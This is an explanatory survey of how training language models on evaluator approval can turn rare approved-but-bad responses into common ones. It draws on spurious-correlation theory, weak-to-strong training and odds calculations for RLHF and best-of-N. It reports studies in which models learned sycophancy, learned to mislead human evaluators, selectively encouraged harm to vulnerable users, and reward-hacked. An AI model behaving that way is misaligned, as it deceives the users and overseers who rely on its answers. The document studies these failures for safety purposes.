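# When training makes rare failures common: minority-group results and policies that seek approval

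## Approval, quality and the rare cases where they disagree

Companies train AI language models partly on approval. Evaluators judge a model's responses, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they approved of. This works because people tend to prefer answers that are correct, clear and useful, so approval usually tracks quality. In rare cases, evaluators approve of a bad response because it looks good.

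In an older line of machine learning research, on spurious correlations, researchers study models that learn to rely on a clue that is right for most of the data but misleading for a small minority. They have produced theorems, benchmarks and remedies, but they usually assume the minority's size is fixed. A model trained on approval writes its own responses, so training can make the misleading cases more common, and results that assume a fixed minority may not apply.

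### Training on approval

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The developer starts from a model that has learned to predict text and fine-tunes it on answers written by people. Evaluators then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. In the survey's running example, the question is who the South African president is, and the evaluator prefers a response that names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source over one that reads "Jacob Zuma". Developers collect comparisons because most people find it easier to choose between two responses than to write an ideal one.

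From the comparisons the developer trains a reward model, a second network that gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that an evaluator prefers y to another response y′ depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of 2 points means about 88%.

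The last stage optimizes the policy, which is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution π over responses to each prompt. The policy produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of those that score well. Without a check, this process can carry the policy far from its starting point and towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate, so developers add a penalty. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the quantity to maximize as

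E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base).

Here π_base is the base policy, the model before this stage, and the KL divergence measures, in nats (a unit of information), how far the new distribution has moved from the old one. A larger β means a weaker penalty and more optimization pressure. Best-of-N is a simpler way to use a reward model and involves no further training. The developer draws N responses from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Increasing N adds optimization pressure, as increasing β does.

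Another AI model can make the comparisons instead of a person, and for mathematics or code an automatic checker can replace the reward model. Checkers can also be wrong, since an incorrect program can pass its tests.

Quality is how good a response is by the measure the evaluator ought to apply. Approval is the score an evaluator gives, whether the evaluator is a person, a weaker model or a reward model. What a person approves, what training rewards and what is good are separate quantities. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured all three on a programming task in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Their measure of quality was correctness, meaning that a program passed every unit test in the benchmark, 34 on average. Human evaluators had ten minutes to judge each program. The training reward, which the researchers designed to imitate those evaluators, checked only the two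 simplest tests. Human verdicts had a correlation of 0.49 with correctness and 0.59 with the training reward.

Researchers worried early about the gap between approval and quality. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) set out reward modeling as a research programme, on the assumption that for many tasks it is easier to judge an outcome than to produce it. They also reproduced a cautionary result from an Atari game, in which researchers had frozen a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it. The agent's score according to the reward model kept rising while its true game score collapsed.

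### Weak teachers and strong students

Approval is likely to become a poorer guide as models outgrow their evaluators. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) simulated this situation by using a small model in place of the human. They trained this weak teacher on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and trained a stronger student on those labels, mistakes included. The student usually outperformed its teacher. On language tasks, GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level teacher recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models, but the results were much poorer on predicting human preferences between ChatGPT responses. The proposed explanation is that the student already has much of the ability the task requires, and the labels only need to bring it out. How well the student does depends heavily on the pattern of the teacher's mistakes. When the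 researchers flipped labels at random, students often kept improving throughout training. When they put the same number of errors on the longest prompts, students soon learned the errors. Burns and colleagues describe weak-to-strong training as a case of removing bias from data that is hard because nobody knows in advance what the bias is.

### Spurious correlations and minority groups

A spurious correlation is a feature that predicts the label in most of the data without determining it. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds, a dataset that has become a common example. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted 95% of the waterbirds onto water backgrounds and 95% of the landbirds onto land backgrounds. A classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and it could be right 95% of the time by using only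 the background.

Bird and background together define four groups. The smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images, or about 1.2%. A standard neural network was 97.3% accurate on average but only 60.0% accurate on the group it handled worst. That group is so small that its 40% error rate barely affects the average.

Sagawa and colleagues treat the training data as a mixture of groups. Each group g has a distribution P_g, which describes its members, and a share q_g of the data, with the shares adding up to one. Both are properties of the dataset, and in Waterbirds the researchers chose the proportions themselves. Work on weak-to-strong training follows the same convention. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) let the minority's fraction differ between the teacher's labelled data and the student's unlabelled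 data, and their theorem about the student's gain takes both fractions as given.

### Approval as the misleading feature

For language models, the way a response looks to the evaluator corresponds to the background, and its quality corresponds to the bird. Evaluators under time pressure tend to favour responses that are assertive, long or in agreement with them. Those features often accompany good answers, but not always. The standard example is sycophancy, as when a user remarks that climate change is a hoax, the model agrees, and the user is pleased.

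| | Is good | Is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Looks good | Approved and good. The usual case; training makes it more likely. | Approved but bad. Rare at first; training makes it more likely as well. |
| Looks bad | Good but disliked, such as an unwelcome correction. Rare; training pushes it out. | Disliked and bad. Training pushes it out, as intended. |

The mismatched cells, approved-but-bad and good-but-disliked, are the minority. In Waterbirds the corresponding groups are on an equal footing: a classifier that relies on the background gets both wrong, and neither of them grows. Optimization ends that symmetry. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, worked out why in a simplified model with a single prompt. When the responses share no features, the logit of a response (its log-probability before normalization) changes at the rate

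π(y) · (r(y) − V),

where V is the policy's current average reward. An approved-but-bad response scores above V and gains probability. A good-but-disliked response scores below V and generally loses it.

The loss does real damage mainly when the disliked response was the best one available. If it was only mediocre, suppressing it can even help. In one simulation, Shang and colleagues gave the best response a reward of 1 and a more probable, mediocre response its true value of 0.8. The policy stalled on the mediocre response. When they scored that response −1 instead, the policy went straight to the best one. Approving a bad response has no such benefit, so that cell matters most here.

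The factor π(y) in the formula gives some protection, because a response that the policy almost never produces has almost no influence on training. Shang and colleagues prove that errors on sufficiently improbable responses barely change the outcome over a limited training time. However, the probability threshold in their theorem shrinks exponentially as training gets longer.

### A share that depends on the policy

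In a fixed dataset the share of the minority is a number. In reinforcement learning the evaluator's inputs are the policy's outputs, so the share is a function of the policy. Let g(x, y) equal 1 if y is an approved-but-bad response to x, and 0 otherwise. The share under a policy π is then

s(π) = the average, over prompts x, of the probability that g(x, y) = 1 when π produces y.

Updating π can change s(π) even if the prompts, evaluator and group definition stay the same. Shapira and colleagues use a measure of this kind for sycophancy, and show that optimization raises it when sycophantic responses are overrepresented among high-reward responses. The effect can be large. If 1% of the base policy's responses to a prompt are bad and these score highest, best-of-100 will return a bad response whenever at least one of the 100 draws is bad, which happens about 63% of the time.

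The share of approved-but-bad responses in the reward model's training comparisons stays fixed, at least for a while, and may be tiny. But the policy changes during training, and the reward model has to score its new output. As the RLHF survey by Liu and colleagues points out, that output may include responses that were rare or absent in the comparisons, and good predictions on the old distribution do not guarantee good behaviour on the new one. A developer can collect fresh comparisons during training, which Leike and colleagues discuss as a way to correct loopholes as the agent finds them. The share of approved-but-bad responses in the reward model's training data then changes with the policy.

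### Three changes that are easy to confuse

When people say that training has made a model's bad behaviour worse, they may mean that approved-but-bad responses have become more frequent. Counting these responses over a representative sample of prompts will reveal this rise in s(π), provided someone can check the true quality of each response.

They may also mean that the bad responses have become worse or more persuasive. This is a within-group shift, in which P_g changes whether or not q_g does. Results that hold for a fixed group may then no longer hold. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports a test on Waterbirds with a different mix of species inside the minority group. Most existing methods lost notable worst-group accuracy, and one dropped by about 35%.

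With language models, whether a change counts as a shift within a group or a rise in the group's share depends on how the group is defined. Wen and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about long passages and found that RLHF hardly changed how often it was right, but evaluators accepted its wrong answers far more often. After training on one of the reward models, the acceptance rate for wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The share of answers that were wrong therefore barely changed, though those answers became more convincing, while the share that were both wrong and approved went up. Approved-but-bad responses are a group of this second kind, so greater persuasiveness can directly increase their share.

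The remaining possibility is a policy that behaves badly with a fixed minority of users or prompts and well with everyone else. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Even when only 2% of the simulated users would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from their background information and to encourage only them. If all users write equally often, the share of bad responses cannot exceed 2% overall, but it can approach 100% among the vulnerable users. An average over all users would hide this, just as average accuracy hides poor results for waterbirds on land. In both cases the group is defined by the inputs and training does not change its size, so this is where the older results are most likely to apply unchanged.

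It is harder to tell which of those results still hold when training can change the share of rare cases. In 2023, Burns and colleagues left open a version of this question, whether a reward model that had learned well from weak labels would hold up under reinforcement learning. Several kinds of evidence bear on this question. Theorems show what follows from stated assumptions, both for fixed data and for a policy in training. Simulations can test the theorems in settings where the researcher has designated one reward as the truth, so the quality of every response is known. Experiments with human and simulated users show how evaluators go wrong. AI companies' reports on their own training runs cover commercial-size models but lack the controls of an experiment. The most direct evidence comes from trials of remedies that researchers first devised for fixed minorities, such as giving the rare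 examples extra weight.

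## Theory for fixed data: what a small minority group does to a learner

Larger models can make more errors on minority groups, even though they usually make fewer on average. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) showed this in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. They trained models of increasing size on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. In CelebA, the task is to recognize blond hair, and blond men are rare. To protect the rare groups, they used upweighting, which divides each example's loss by its group's share of the training data so that every group counts equally.

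On CelebA, the smallest network misclassified 25.6% of the worst group's test images. Wider networks had lower average error, but their worst-group error rose above 60%. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, while large models that classified every training image correctly, including the minority images, did no better than 42.4%. The large models had memorized the minority images, which did not help them classify new ones.

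### Why size can hurt the minority

A large enough model can reach zero training error in more than one way. It can rely on the background and memorize the exceptions, which are the minority images, or rely on the bird and memorize the images in which the bird is hard to make out. Sagawa and colleagues proposed that training tends towards whichever solution needs less memorization. They proved a version of this for a linear model, where the memorization needed grows with the number of minority examples if the model relies on the misleading feature, and with the size of the whole dataset if it relies on the true one.

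The minority's share of the data therefore matters, as does how noisy the misleading signal is compared with the true one. The researchers varied both in a simulation with 3,000 training examples. With a 10% minority and a true signal that had 100 times the noise variance of the misleading one, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the error of very large models levelled off at about 55%. When the groups were equal in size, or when the misleading signal was the noisier of the two, larger models did better on the worst group. The theorem covers an extreme case, with a minority of at most 1 in 2,001 and an almost noiseless misleading feature. In that case, a sufficiently large linear model gets at least two thirds of its worst group wrong, which is worse than guessing, while a model that cannot memorize can keep its worst-group error below one quarter.

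Upweighting fails in large models because it increases the penalty for training errors, which these models no longer make. In the linear analysis, once a model can separate the training data perfectly, training converges to the max-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training example. That classifier is the same whatever the weights. Subsampling, which discards majority examples at random until all groups are the same size, does change the classifier. It removes most of the examples that a model that relies on the bird would have had to memorize. On CelebA, subsampling left only 3.4% of the data, but a large model trained on it had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small model with upweighting. The two models had nearly the same average error.

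The harm in the 2020 experiments came from large models making upweighting ineffective, so those results do not show that size is harmful in itself. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) reports that under ordinary training, without upweighting, larger models did no worse on rare groups. Larger pre-trained models did better on Waterbirds and on MultiNLI, a language task in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The results for pre-trained models are more relevant to language models, which are also pre-trained.

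### Minimizing the worst group's loss

Subsampling throws data away. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) keeps all of it and changes the objective. Ordinary training looks for the model θ with the lowest average loss, whereas group DRO looks for

min over θ of max over groups g of E_g[loss(θ; x, y)],

where E_g is the average over group g. Sagawa and colleagues, in the paper that introduced Waterbirds, derived this objective from the aim of doing well on any mixture of the groups. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. A model with a low worst-group loss is therefore safe under every possible set of shares, provided that the members of each group stay the same. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high loss as it samples them, and updates the model using those weights.

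Group DRO also fails when the network memorizes its training data. A network that fits every training example has almost no loss in any group, which leaves group DRO with nothing to correct. On CelebA, both ordinary training and group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. Stopping training early or heavily penalizing large weights prevented a perfect fit and made group DRO effective. With the heavy penalty, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 86.7% for group DRO and 37.8% for ordinary training. The network still generalized less well on small groups than on large ones, and an adjustment that focused training more on the small groups raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

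Upweighting also recovered once the models could no longer memorize the training data. With tuned regularization, it reached 88.0% accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds, close to group DRO's 91.4%. But on MultiNLI it reached only 64.8%, slightly below ordinary training, while group DRO reached 77.7%. Fixed weights can overemphasize a rare group at the expense of the others, and Sagawa and colleagues give an example in which no choice of weights produces the group DRO solution.

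These forms of subsampling, upweighting and group DRO all require the developer to know which group each training example belongs to. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) points out that in practice the groups often have no labels and nobody knows how they formed. Labelling is especially hard for approved-but-bad responses, because the developer has to find the responses that misled the evaluator.

### A weak teacher and two sets of shares

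The work described so far uses correct training labels, but in weak-to-strong training the labels come from a teacher that may itself have learned from unbalanced data. In the talk *Virtues and Pitfalls of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lei gives two reasons why a student might still outperform such a teacher. The student may have knowledge that the teacher lacks, or it may use the same knowledge more efficiently when learning from limited data. Liu, Dong and Lei study the second reason in a setting where they can calculate the errors of both models.

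Their task is to predict a number y. Each input has core features z, which determine the answer, and group features ξ, which indicate the group. In their illustration a model has to tell cows from camels: z describes the animal, and ξ describes whether the background is typical for it. The true rule is

y = z·β* + noise,

with the same coefficients β* in both groups. There are many core features, d_z of them, and few group features. In the majority, the group features scatter around zero. In the minority they scatter around a different point, at a displacement μ_ξ.

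A perfect model would not use the group features ξ, but the teacher's representation contains both z and the products of z with p_T − 1 combinations of those features. The teacher can therefore treat the same animal differently against different backgrounds. The correct coefficients on these products are zero, but a teacher that learns from limited and noisy data will get them slightly wrong. The student's representation has the same form with p_S − 1 combinations, where p_S is no larger than p_T.

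The teacher learns from n labelled examples with minority share η_ℓ. It then labels N new examples, whose minority share is η_u, and the student learns from these pseudolabels. The remaining symbols are as follows.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| η_t | Minority share in the test data: ½ for a balanced test, 1 for the minority alone, 0 for the majority alone |
| σ_y² | Variance of the noise in the true labels |
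| σ_ξ² | Variance of the group features within each group |
| γ_z, ν_z | Limits of d_z/n and d_z/N as all three numbers grow; small values mean plentiful labels and plentiful pseudolabels |
| μ_T, μ_S | The displacement μ_ξ between the groups, as it appears in the teacher's and the student's combinations |
| Ξ | Matrix of overlaps between the teacher's and the student's combinations of group features |
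| ‖Ξ‖_F² | Sum of the squared entries of Ξ: 0 if the combinations are unrelated, p_S − 1 if the teacher's cover all of the student's |

Error here means average squared error beyond the unavoidable noise. Theorem 1 gives the teacher's:

σ_y² γ_z · [ p_T + (η_t − η_ℓ)² ‖μ_T‖² / σ_ξ² ].

The term p_T is the cost of estimating many coefficients from noisy labels. The other term is the cost of testing the teacher on a different mixture from the one it learned from, and it grows as the groups move further apart. Theorem 2 gives the student's error:

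σ_y² γ_z · [ 1 + ‖Ξ‖_F² + ‖(η_u − η_ℓ) μ_T + (η_t − η_u) Ξμ_S‖² / σ_ξ² + a term of order ν_z ].

The last term approaches zero as the number of pseudolabels grows. Both formulas are best read as approximations for a teacher with many more labels than features. Ordinary regression on d normally distributed features has an exact error of σ_y² d/(n − d − 1), which is noticeably larger than σ_y² d/n unless n is much larger than d.

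### When the student beats its teacher

Suppose that the teacher's labelled data and the student's unlabelled data have the same minority share, so that η_u = η_ℓ. With plentiful pseudolabels, subtracting the student's bracket from the teacher's leaves

(p_T − 1 − ‖Ξ‖_F²) + (η_t − η_ℓ)² (‖μ_T‖² − ‖Ξμ_S‖²) / σ_ξ².

The first part cannot be negative, because ‖Ξ‖_F² is at most p_S − 1. Liu and colleagues treat the second part as non-negative too, which is right whenever the norm of Ξμ_S is at most that of μ_T, including when Ξ = 0. The student then beats its teacher, by a larger margin when the two models encode the groups differently. If they encode the groups identically, both parts are zero and the student only matches its teacher.

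The case Ξ = 0 shows why matching the shares helps. Here the student lacks the features to copy the teacher's background-dependent mistakes, so it learns roughly their average over the unlabelled data. The teacher is most reliable near the average of its labelled data. If the unlabelled data have a different average, the student learns larger mistakes, and the penalty grows with (η_u − η_ℓ)².

The best η_u moves away from η_ℓ and towards the test share when the models' group features overlap and the groups are also far apart in the student's features. In Liu and colleagues' calculations for a teacher with η_ℓ = 0.1 and a balanced test, the best η_u rose from 0.10 to 0.34 as ‖μ_S‖² increased from 0.1 to 10.

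Liu and colleagues also give an example in which the student fails. The teacher's data have a minority share of 0.4, the unlabelled data have 0.1, the test is balanced and Ξ = 0. Write s for ‖μ_T‖²/σ_ξ², the separation between the groups. The brackets become

- teacher: p_T + (0.5 − 0.4)² s = p_T + 0.01s
- student: 1 + (0.1 − 0.4)² s = 1 + 0.09s, plus the positive term of order ν_z.

The teacher's bracket minus the student's is at most p_T − 1 − 0.08s. When s > 12.5(p_T − 1), this is negative, and no number of pseudolabels can make the student better than the teacher. With p_T = 2 and s = 20, the teacher's bracket is 2.2 and the student's is 2.8. The student's would be 1 if the unlabelled data also had a minority share of 0.4. Even when the student is worse than the teacher, its error is the same on both groups if Ξ = 0 and pseudolabels are plentiful.

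The threshold depends on a questionable step in the proof. If an input belongs to the minority with probability η, the average of ξξᵀ is σ_ξ²I + η μ_ξμ_ξᵀ. The proof uses η² instead of η in this matrix, which leaves out the variation between the groups. Restoring that variation reverses the result of the example. With p_T = 2, s = 20 and a student whose features do not distinguish the groups, the teacher's bracket becomes about 2.07 and the student's about 1.31. When Ξ = 0, the test is balanced and pseudolabels are plentiful, the corrected formula implies that the student outperforms the teacher at every separation and for all shares up to one half. A mismatch in shares still increases this student's error, and the student can still do worse than its teacher on a test of majority examples alone. The claim that mismatched shares reduce the gain is therefore better supported than the figure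 of 12.5.

### Tests on image datasets

Liu and colleagues checked the predicted pattern on four image classification datasets. They formed ten teacher–student pairs from five pre-trained vision models and trained only the final classification layer of each model. They measured the gain as the student's accuracy minus the teacher's on a balanced test set.

In both experiments, the researchers held the amount of unlabelled data constant and raised the minority's share of it. In one, the teacher learned from balanced data, and the minority's share of the unlabelled data started at zero. In the other, the teacher learned from data with the dataset's original minority share, and the minority's share of the unlabelled data rose from that level to one half.

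| Dataset | Spurious correlation | Original minority share | Balanced teacher: pairs whose gain rose | Biased teacher: pairs whose gain fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Bird type and background | 5% | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| BFFHQ | Age and gender in photographs of faces | 0.5% | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| BG-COCO | Cats indoors, dogs outdoors | 5% | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| ImageNet-9 | Object and background | 0% | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

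The results for the balanced teacher fit the usual advice to include more minority examples, but those for the biased teacher go against it. With the biased teacher, the average gain was positive on all four datasets when the unlabelled data were as unbalanced as the teacher's, and it shrank as the researchers balanced the unlabelled data. The teacher and the test set stayed the same, so a smaller gain means that the student became less accurate. Worst-group gains also fell for seven or eight of the ten pairs on each of the three datasets with a defined worst group, so the minority did not benefit either.

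Balancing helped in the subsampling experiments on CelebA and Waterbirds because the minority examples had correct labels. Here a biased teacher labels them, so adding minority examples probably also adds mistakes. Results from students trained with a biased teacher and balanced unlabelled data support this explanation. The examples on which these students were most confident came almost entirely from the majority, and teacher and student nearly always labelled them correctly. Liu and colleagues used this observation to design a retraining method that concentrates on high-confidence examples.

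The experiments support the direction of the effect that the theory predicts more than they support its quantitative predictions. The theorems are about regression, while the experiments used classification, and in each experiment some pairs moved in the opposite direction from the prediction. All the tests used images, so they do not show how large the effect would be for language models.

### What the theorems assume

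The shares η_ℓ, η_u and η_t are set from outside before training. Liu and colleagues remark that the teacher's share is usually given, while the person who collects the unlabelled data can choose η_u.

The majority and the minority have the same true function, with coefficients β*, the same distribution of core features, and the same amount of label noise. Minority examples differ only in their group features, so they are inherently no harder to judge. Approved-but-bad responses may well be harder to judge, for instance when an error lies in a step that the evaluator cannot check.

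The teacher's error comes entirely from limited, noisy data. Both models' representations include z, so both can express the true rule. Liu and colleagues prove that a teacher with unlimited labels learns this rule exactly, however small the minority's share, and that a student with unlimited pseudolabels from that teacher learns it too. Both error formulas contain the factor γ_z, which shrinks as the number of labels per core feature grows. The assumption that error comes only from limited, noisy data does not fit an evaluator who consistently prefers confident wrong answers, because collecting more of that evaluator's judgements would estimate the preference more precisely without correcting it.

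## Theory for a policy in training: how the rare cases become common

Training changes the minority's share of a policy's responses, and Shapira and colleagues derived a formula for that share. They first take the reward r(x, y) as given and calculate how optimizing it changes the frequency of a behaviour. Their example is sycophancy, but the algebra holds for any group of responses, including bad responses that are approved.

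### The odds formula

The RLHF objective, average reward minus a KL penalty, has an exact solution if the policy can be any probability distribution. For each prompt, the ideal policy is

π_β(y) = π_base(y) · e^(βr(y)) / Z,

where Z is the average of e^(βr) under the base policy and makes the probabilities add up to one. The ideal policy contains the same responses as the base policy. It only reweights them, by a factor that grows exponentially with reward.

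Let s₀ be a group's share under the base policy. Let m¹ be the average of e^(βr) over the group's members and m⁰ the average over all other responses, both weighted by the base policy's probabilities. Reweighting turns the group's probability into s₀m¹/Z and the probability of everything else into (1 − s₀)m⁰/Z. Dividing one by the other gives the group's new odds:

new odds = s₀/(1 − s₀) · m¹/m⁰.

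The group grows whenever m¹ exceeds m⁰, and the multiplier m¹/m⁰ does not depend on how rare the group was.

An invented example shows how fast the group's share can grow. Suppose that 1% of the base policy's responses to a prompt belong to the group, and that each scores 2 points more than every other response, enough to win about 88% of comparisons. The starting odds are 1 to 99, and the multiplier is e^(2β).

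| β | Odds multiplied by | Group's share | KL divergence from the base policy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 0 |
| 1 | 7.4 | 6.9% | 0.08 |
| 2 | 54.6 | 35.5% | 0.99 |
| 3 | 403 | 80.3% | 3.20 |

The group makes up half of all responses at β ≈ 2.3. Moving it from 1% to 50% costs

0.5 · ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.99) ≈ 1.61 nats.

The pressure needed for a group to become common rises much more slowly than its rarity. A group with a base share of one in a million is ten thousand times rarer than one with a base share of 1%, but with the same 2-point advantage it reaches 50% at β ≈ 6.9, only three times the pressure.

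The formula applies to one prompt at a time, so how much an average share of 1% can grow depends on how the bad responses are spread across prompts. If 1% of prompts always get a bad response and the others never do, the ideal policy leaves the share at 1%. If every prompt gets a bad response 1% of the time, the share can grow as in the table.

### Which way the share moves

Shapira and colleagues state their main result as a covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. For any bounded measure g of a response, the ideal policy changes its average by

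Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z,

with the covariance taken under the base policy. When g is 1 for members of the group and 0 for other responses, this equals s₀(1 − s₀)(m¹ − m⁰)/Z, which is the odds formula in another form. A developer who can recognize members of the group could in principle estimate all of these terms before training, by sampling from the base policy and scoring the samples.

When β is small, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the change is approximately

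β · s₀(1 − s₀) · (average reward of members − average reward of the rest).

Under weak optimization, the group grows if evaluators score its members higher on average than non-members. This mean-gap condition gives the direction of the first small step but underestimates later ones. In the example above, it predicts a share of about 3.0% at β = 1, less than half the true figure.

Shapira and colleagues remark that a base policy that is confident in its own knowledge, and so almost never agrees with a false belief, is effectively safe from amplification because of the factor s₀(1 − s₀). This is true only at modest pressure. With a base share of 0.01% and the same 2-point advantage, the share is below 0.1% at β = 1 but reaches 3.9% at β = 3.

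Rare failures can become common even when the reward tracks quality well overall. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs, one of which is a "hack" that the base policy produces 2% of the time. Reward and acceptability are positively correlated over the base policy's outputs, but the hack has the highest reward, so strong optimization moves probability towards it.

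### Best-of-N

Best-of-N has its own version of the theorem. Let U(y) be the reward quantile of a response, meaning the probability that a new draw from the base policy scores no higher. Shapira and colleagues prove that selecting the best of N draws changes the group's share by

N · Cov(g, U^(N−1)).

The quantile depends only on how responses rank, so a lead of 200 points counts the same as a lead of 2. Apart from ties, the formula also describes the actual selection procedure exactly, whereas training a network only approximates the ideal policy.

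If members of a group always outrank the rest, the group's new share is 1 − (1 − s₀)^N, the chance that at least one of N draws is a member. A group with a base share s₀ of 1% rises to 14.9% at N = 16, 47.4% at N = 64 and 92.4% at N = 256.

No reward model can do worse than this, because it can only select a member of the group that the base policy has drawn. The group's share therefore never exceeds N times its base share. Rarity is a stronger protection here than in training. If the reward model ranks the group above everything else, the group reaches a 50% share at N = 69 when its base share is 1%, but only at about N = 693,000 when its base share is one in a million.

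### A few high scorers can reverse the trend

Groups are rarely as uniform as in the first example. Suppose the group again makes up 1% of base responses and all other responses score 0. Within the group, 99% of responses are clumsy and score −1, while the other 1% are convincing and score 3. The group's mean score is −0.96, so the mean-gap condition predicts that training will make the group rarer.

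| β | Group's share of all responses | Convincing members' share of the group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.57% | 35.5% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 96.8% |
| 3 | 45.0% | 99.9% |

The prediction is right at first. A developer who stopped at β = 1 would find bad responses less common than before training. Above β ≈ 1.45, however, they are more common than before training, because the highest scores increasingly dominate an average of exponentials as β grows. Best-of-N shows the same reversal. The share of bad responses stays below 1% until N passes 100, then climbs to 9.7% at N = 1,024.

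Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which the reversal is welcome. All sycophantic responses score 1, most corrections score 0, and a few corrections score much higher. Weak optimization then increases sycophancy, but strong optimization reduces it. A trend measured at one level of optimization therefore does not reliably predict the trend at another, whether the exceptional responses are sycophantic or corrections.

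The last column of the table shows a shift within the group. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on training diffusion models with rewards, points out that the ideal policy multiplies the ratio between the probabilities of any two responses by the exponential of β times their reward difference. This also applies to two members of the same group, so unless all members have the same reward, the group's composition shifts towards the responses the evaluator scores highest, even at a value of β where the group's total share is unchanged.

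That shift could be an improvement if the evaluator can still tell bad responses from very bad ones. But if bad responses differ mainly in how well their faults are hidden, the ones that remain will be the most deceptive. The evaluator's error rate on the base policy's bad responses would then underestimate its error rate on the trained policy's.

### How evaluators' bias becomes a reward advantage

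Optimization acts on a reward advantage that is already there. To find where it comes from, Shapira and colleagues consider a reward model with unlimited comparisons and no restriction on the scores it can assign. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the evaluators correctly, the learned scores satisfy

r(y₁) − r(y₀) = ln[P/(1 − P)],

where P is the probability that evaluators prefer y₁ to y₀. Let y₁ be a response that agrees with the user's false belief and y₀ one that corrects it. Averaging the right-hand side over such mixed pairs gives a measure of the evaluators' bias, and it equals the average reward advantage of agreement. Collecting more comparisons from the same evaluators would not remove this advantage.

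Agreeing responses can win most comparisons with corrections and still have a lower average reward. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses beat a correction 70% of the time, while the tenth is so poor that it wins once in 10,000 comparisons. Agreeing responses then win 63% of comparisons overall, but the tenth response's very low reward brings their average 0.16 points below that of corrections. Shapira and colleagues prove that such cases exist for any win rate below 100%.

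These cases are not very reassuring, though, because the mean gap determines the effect of training only when optimization is weak. In this example, agreement starts to gain probability at about β = 0.04, and at β = 1 training multiplies its odds by 2.1. The few terrible responses lower the average at first, then lose nearly all their probability.

Real preferences may not fit the Bradley–Terry model. Shapira and colleagues show that the evaluators' bias still produces a reward advantage if it is large enough compared with the reward model's errors on mixed pairs. For example, if all true and predicted preference probabilities on these pairs lie between 10% and 90%, and the predictions are off by 2 percentage points on average, then an average bias of more than 0.22 in log-odds is enough. That is equivalent to winning about 56% of comparisons. The threshold is higher when the errors are larger,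 and if the bias is below it, the learned advantage can have the wrong sign. In one of their constructed examples, the bias is 0.316 towards agreement but the learned advantage is −0.066.

The theory does not explain why evaluators would have such a bias. They might find agreement more supportive or share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person is especially likely to hold the misconception. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, add the untested hypothesis that stressful working conditions push many raters' judgements in the same direction.

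### Where training departs from the ideal

If the base share is exactly zero, the odds formula gives zero however high the reward. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes the same limit: as β grows without bound, the ideal policy maximizes reward only over responses that the reference model can produce. This guarantee rarely applies to language models, because they usually give even absurd responses some tiny probability. A response that a model has "never produced" is generally one that has not appeared in the samples so far.

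The ideal policy also depends on a penalty that ties it to the base policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent training runs omit this KL penalty. Others might keep a penalty but measure it from a recently updated policy. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) shows that repeated updates of this kind accumulate and increasingly concentrate the policy on the highest-scoring outputs. In the first example, three rounds at β = 1, each anchored to the previous round's result, would end at the same 80.3% as one round at β = 3.

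When an automatic checker only accepts or rejects, a wrong answer that passes gets the same reward as a correct one. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, restate the known consequence that the ideal policy keeps the base policy's odds between equally rewarded responses. If the base policy gives a correct answer 40% of the time, a wrong answer that passes 4% of the time and a rejected answer 56% of the time, the wrong answers that pass can rise to at most 4/44, or 9.1%. Graded approval has no such limit when the bad responses score highest.

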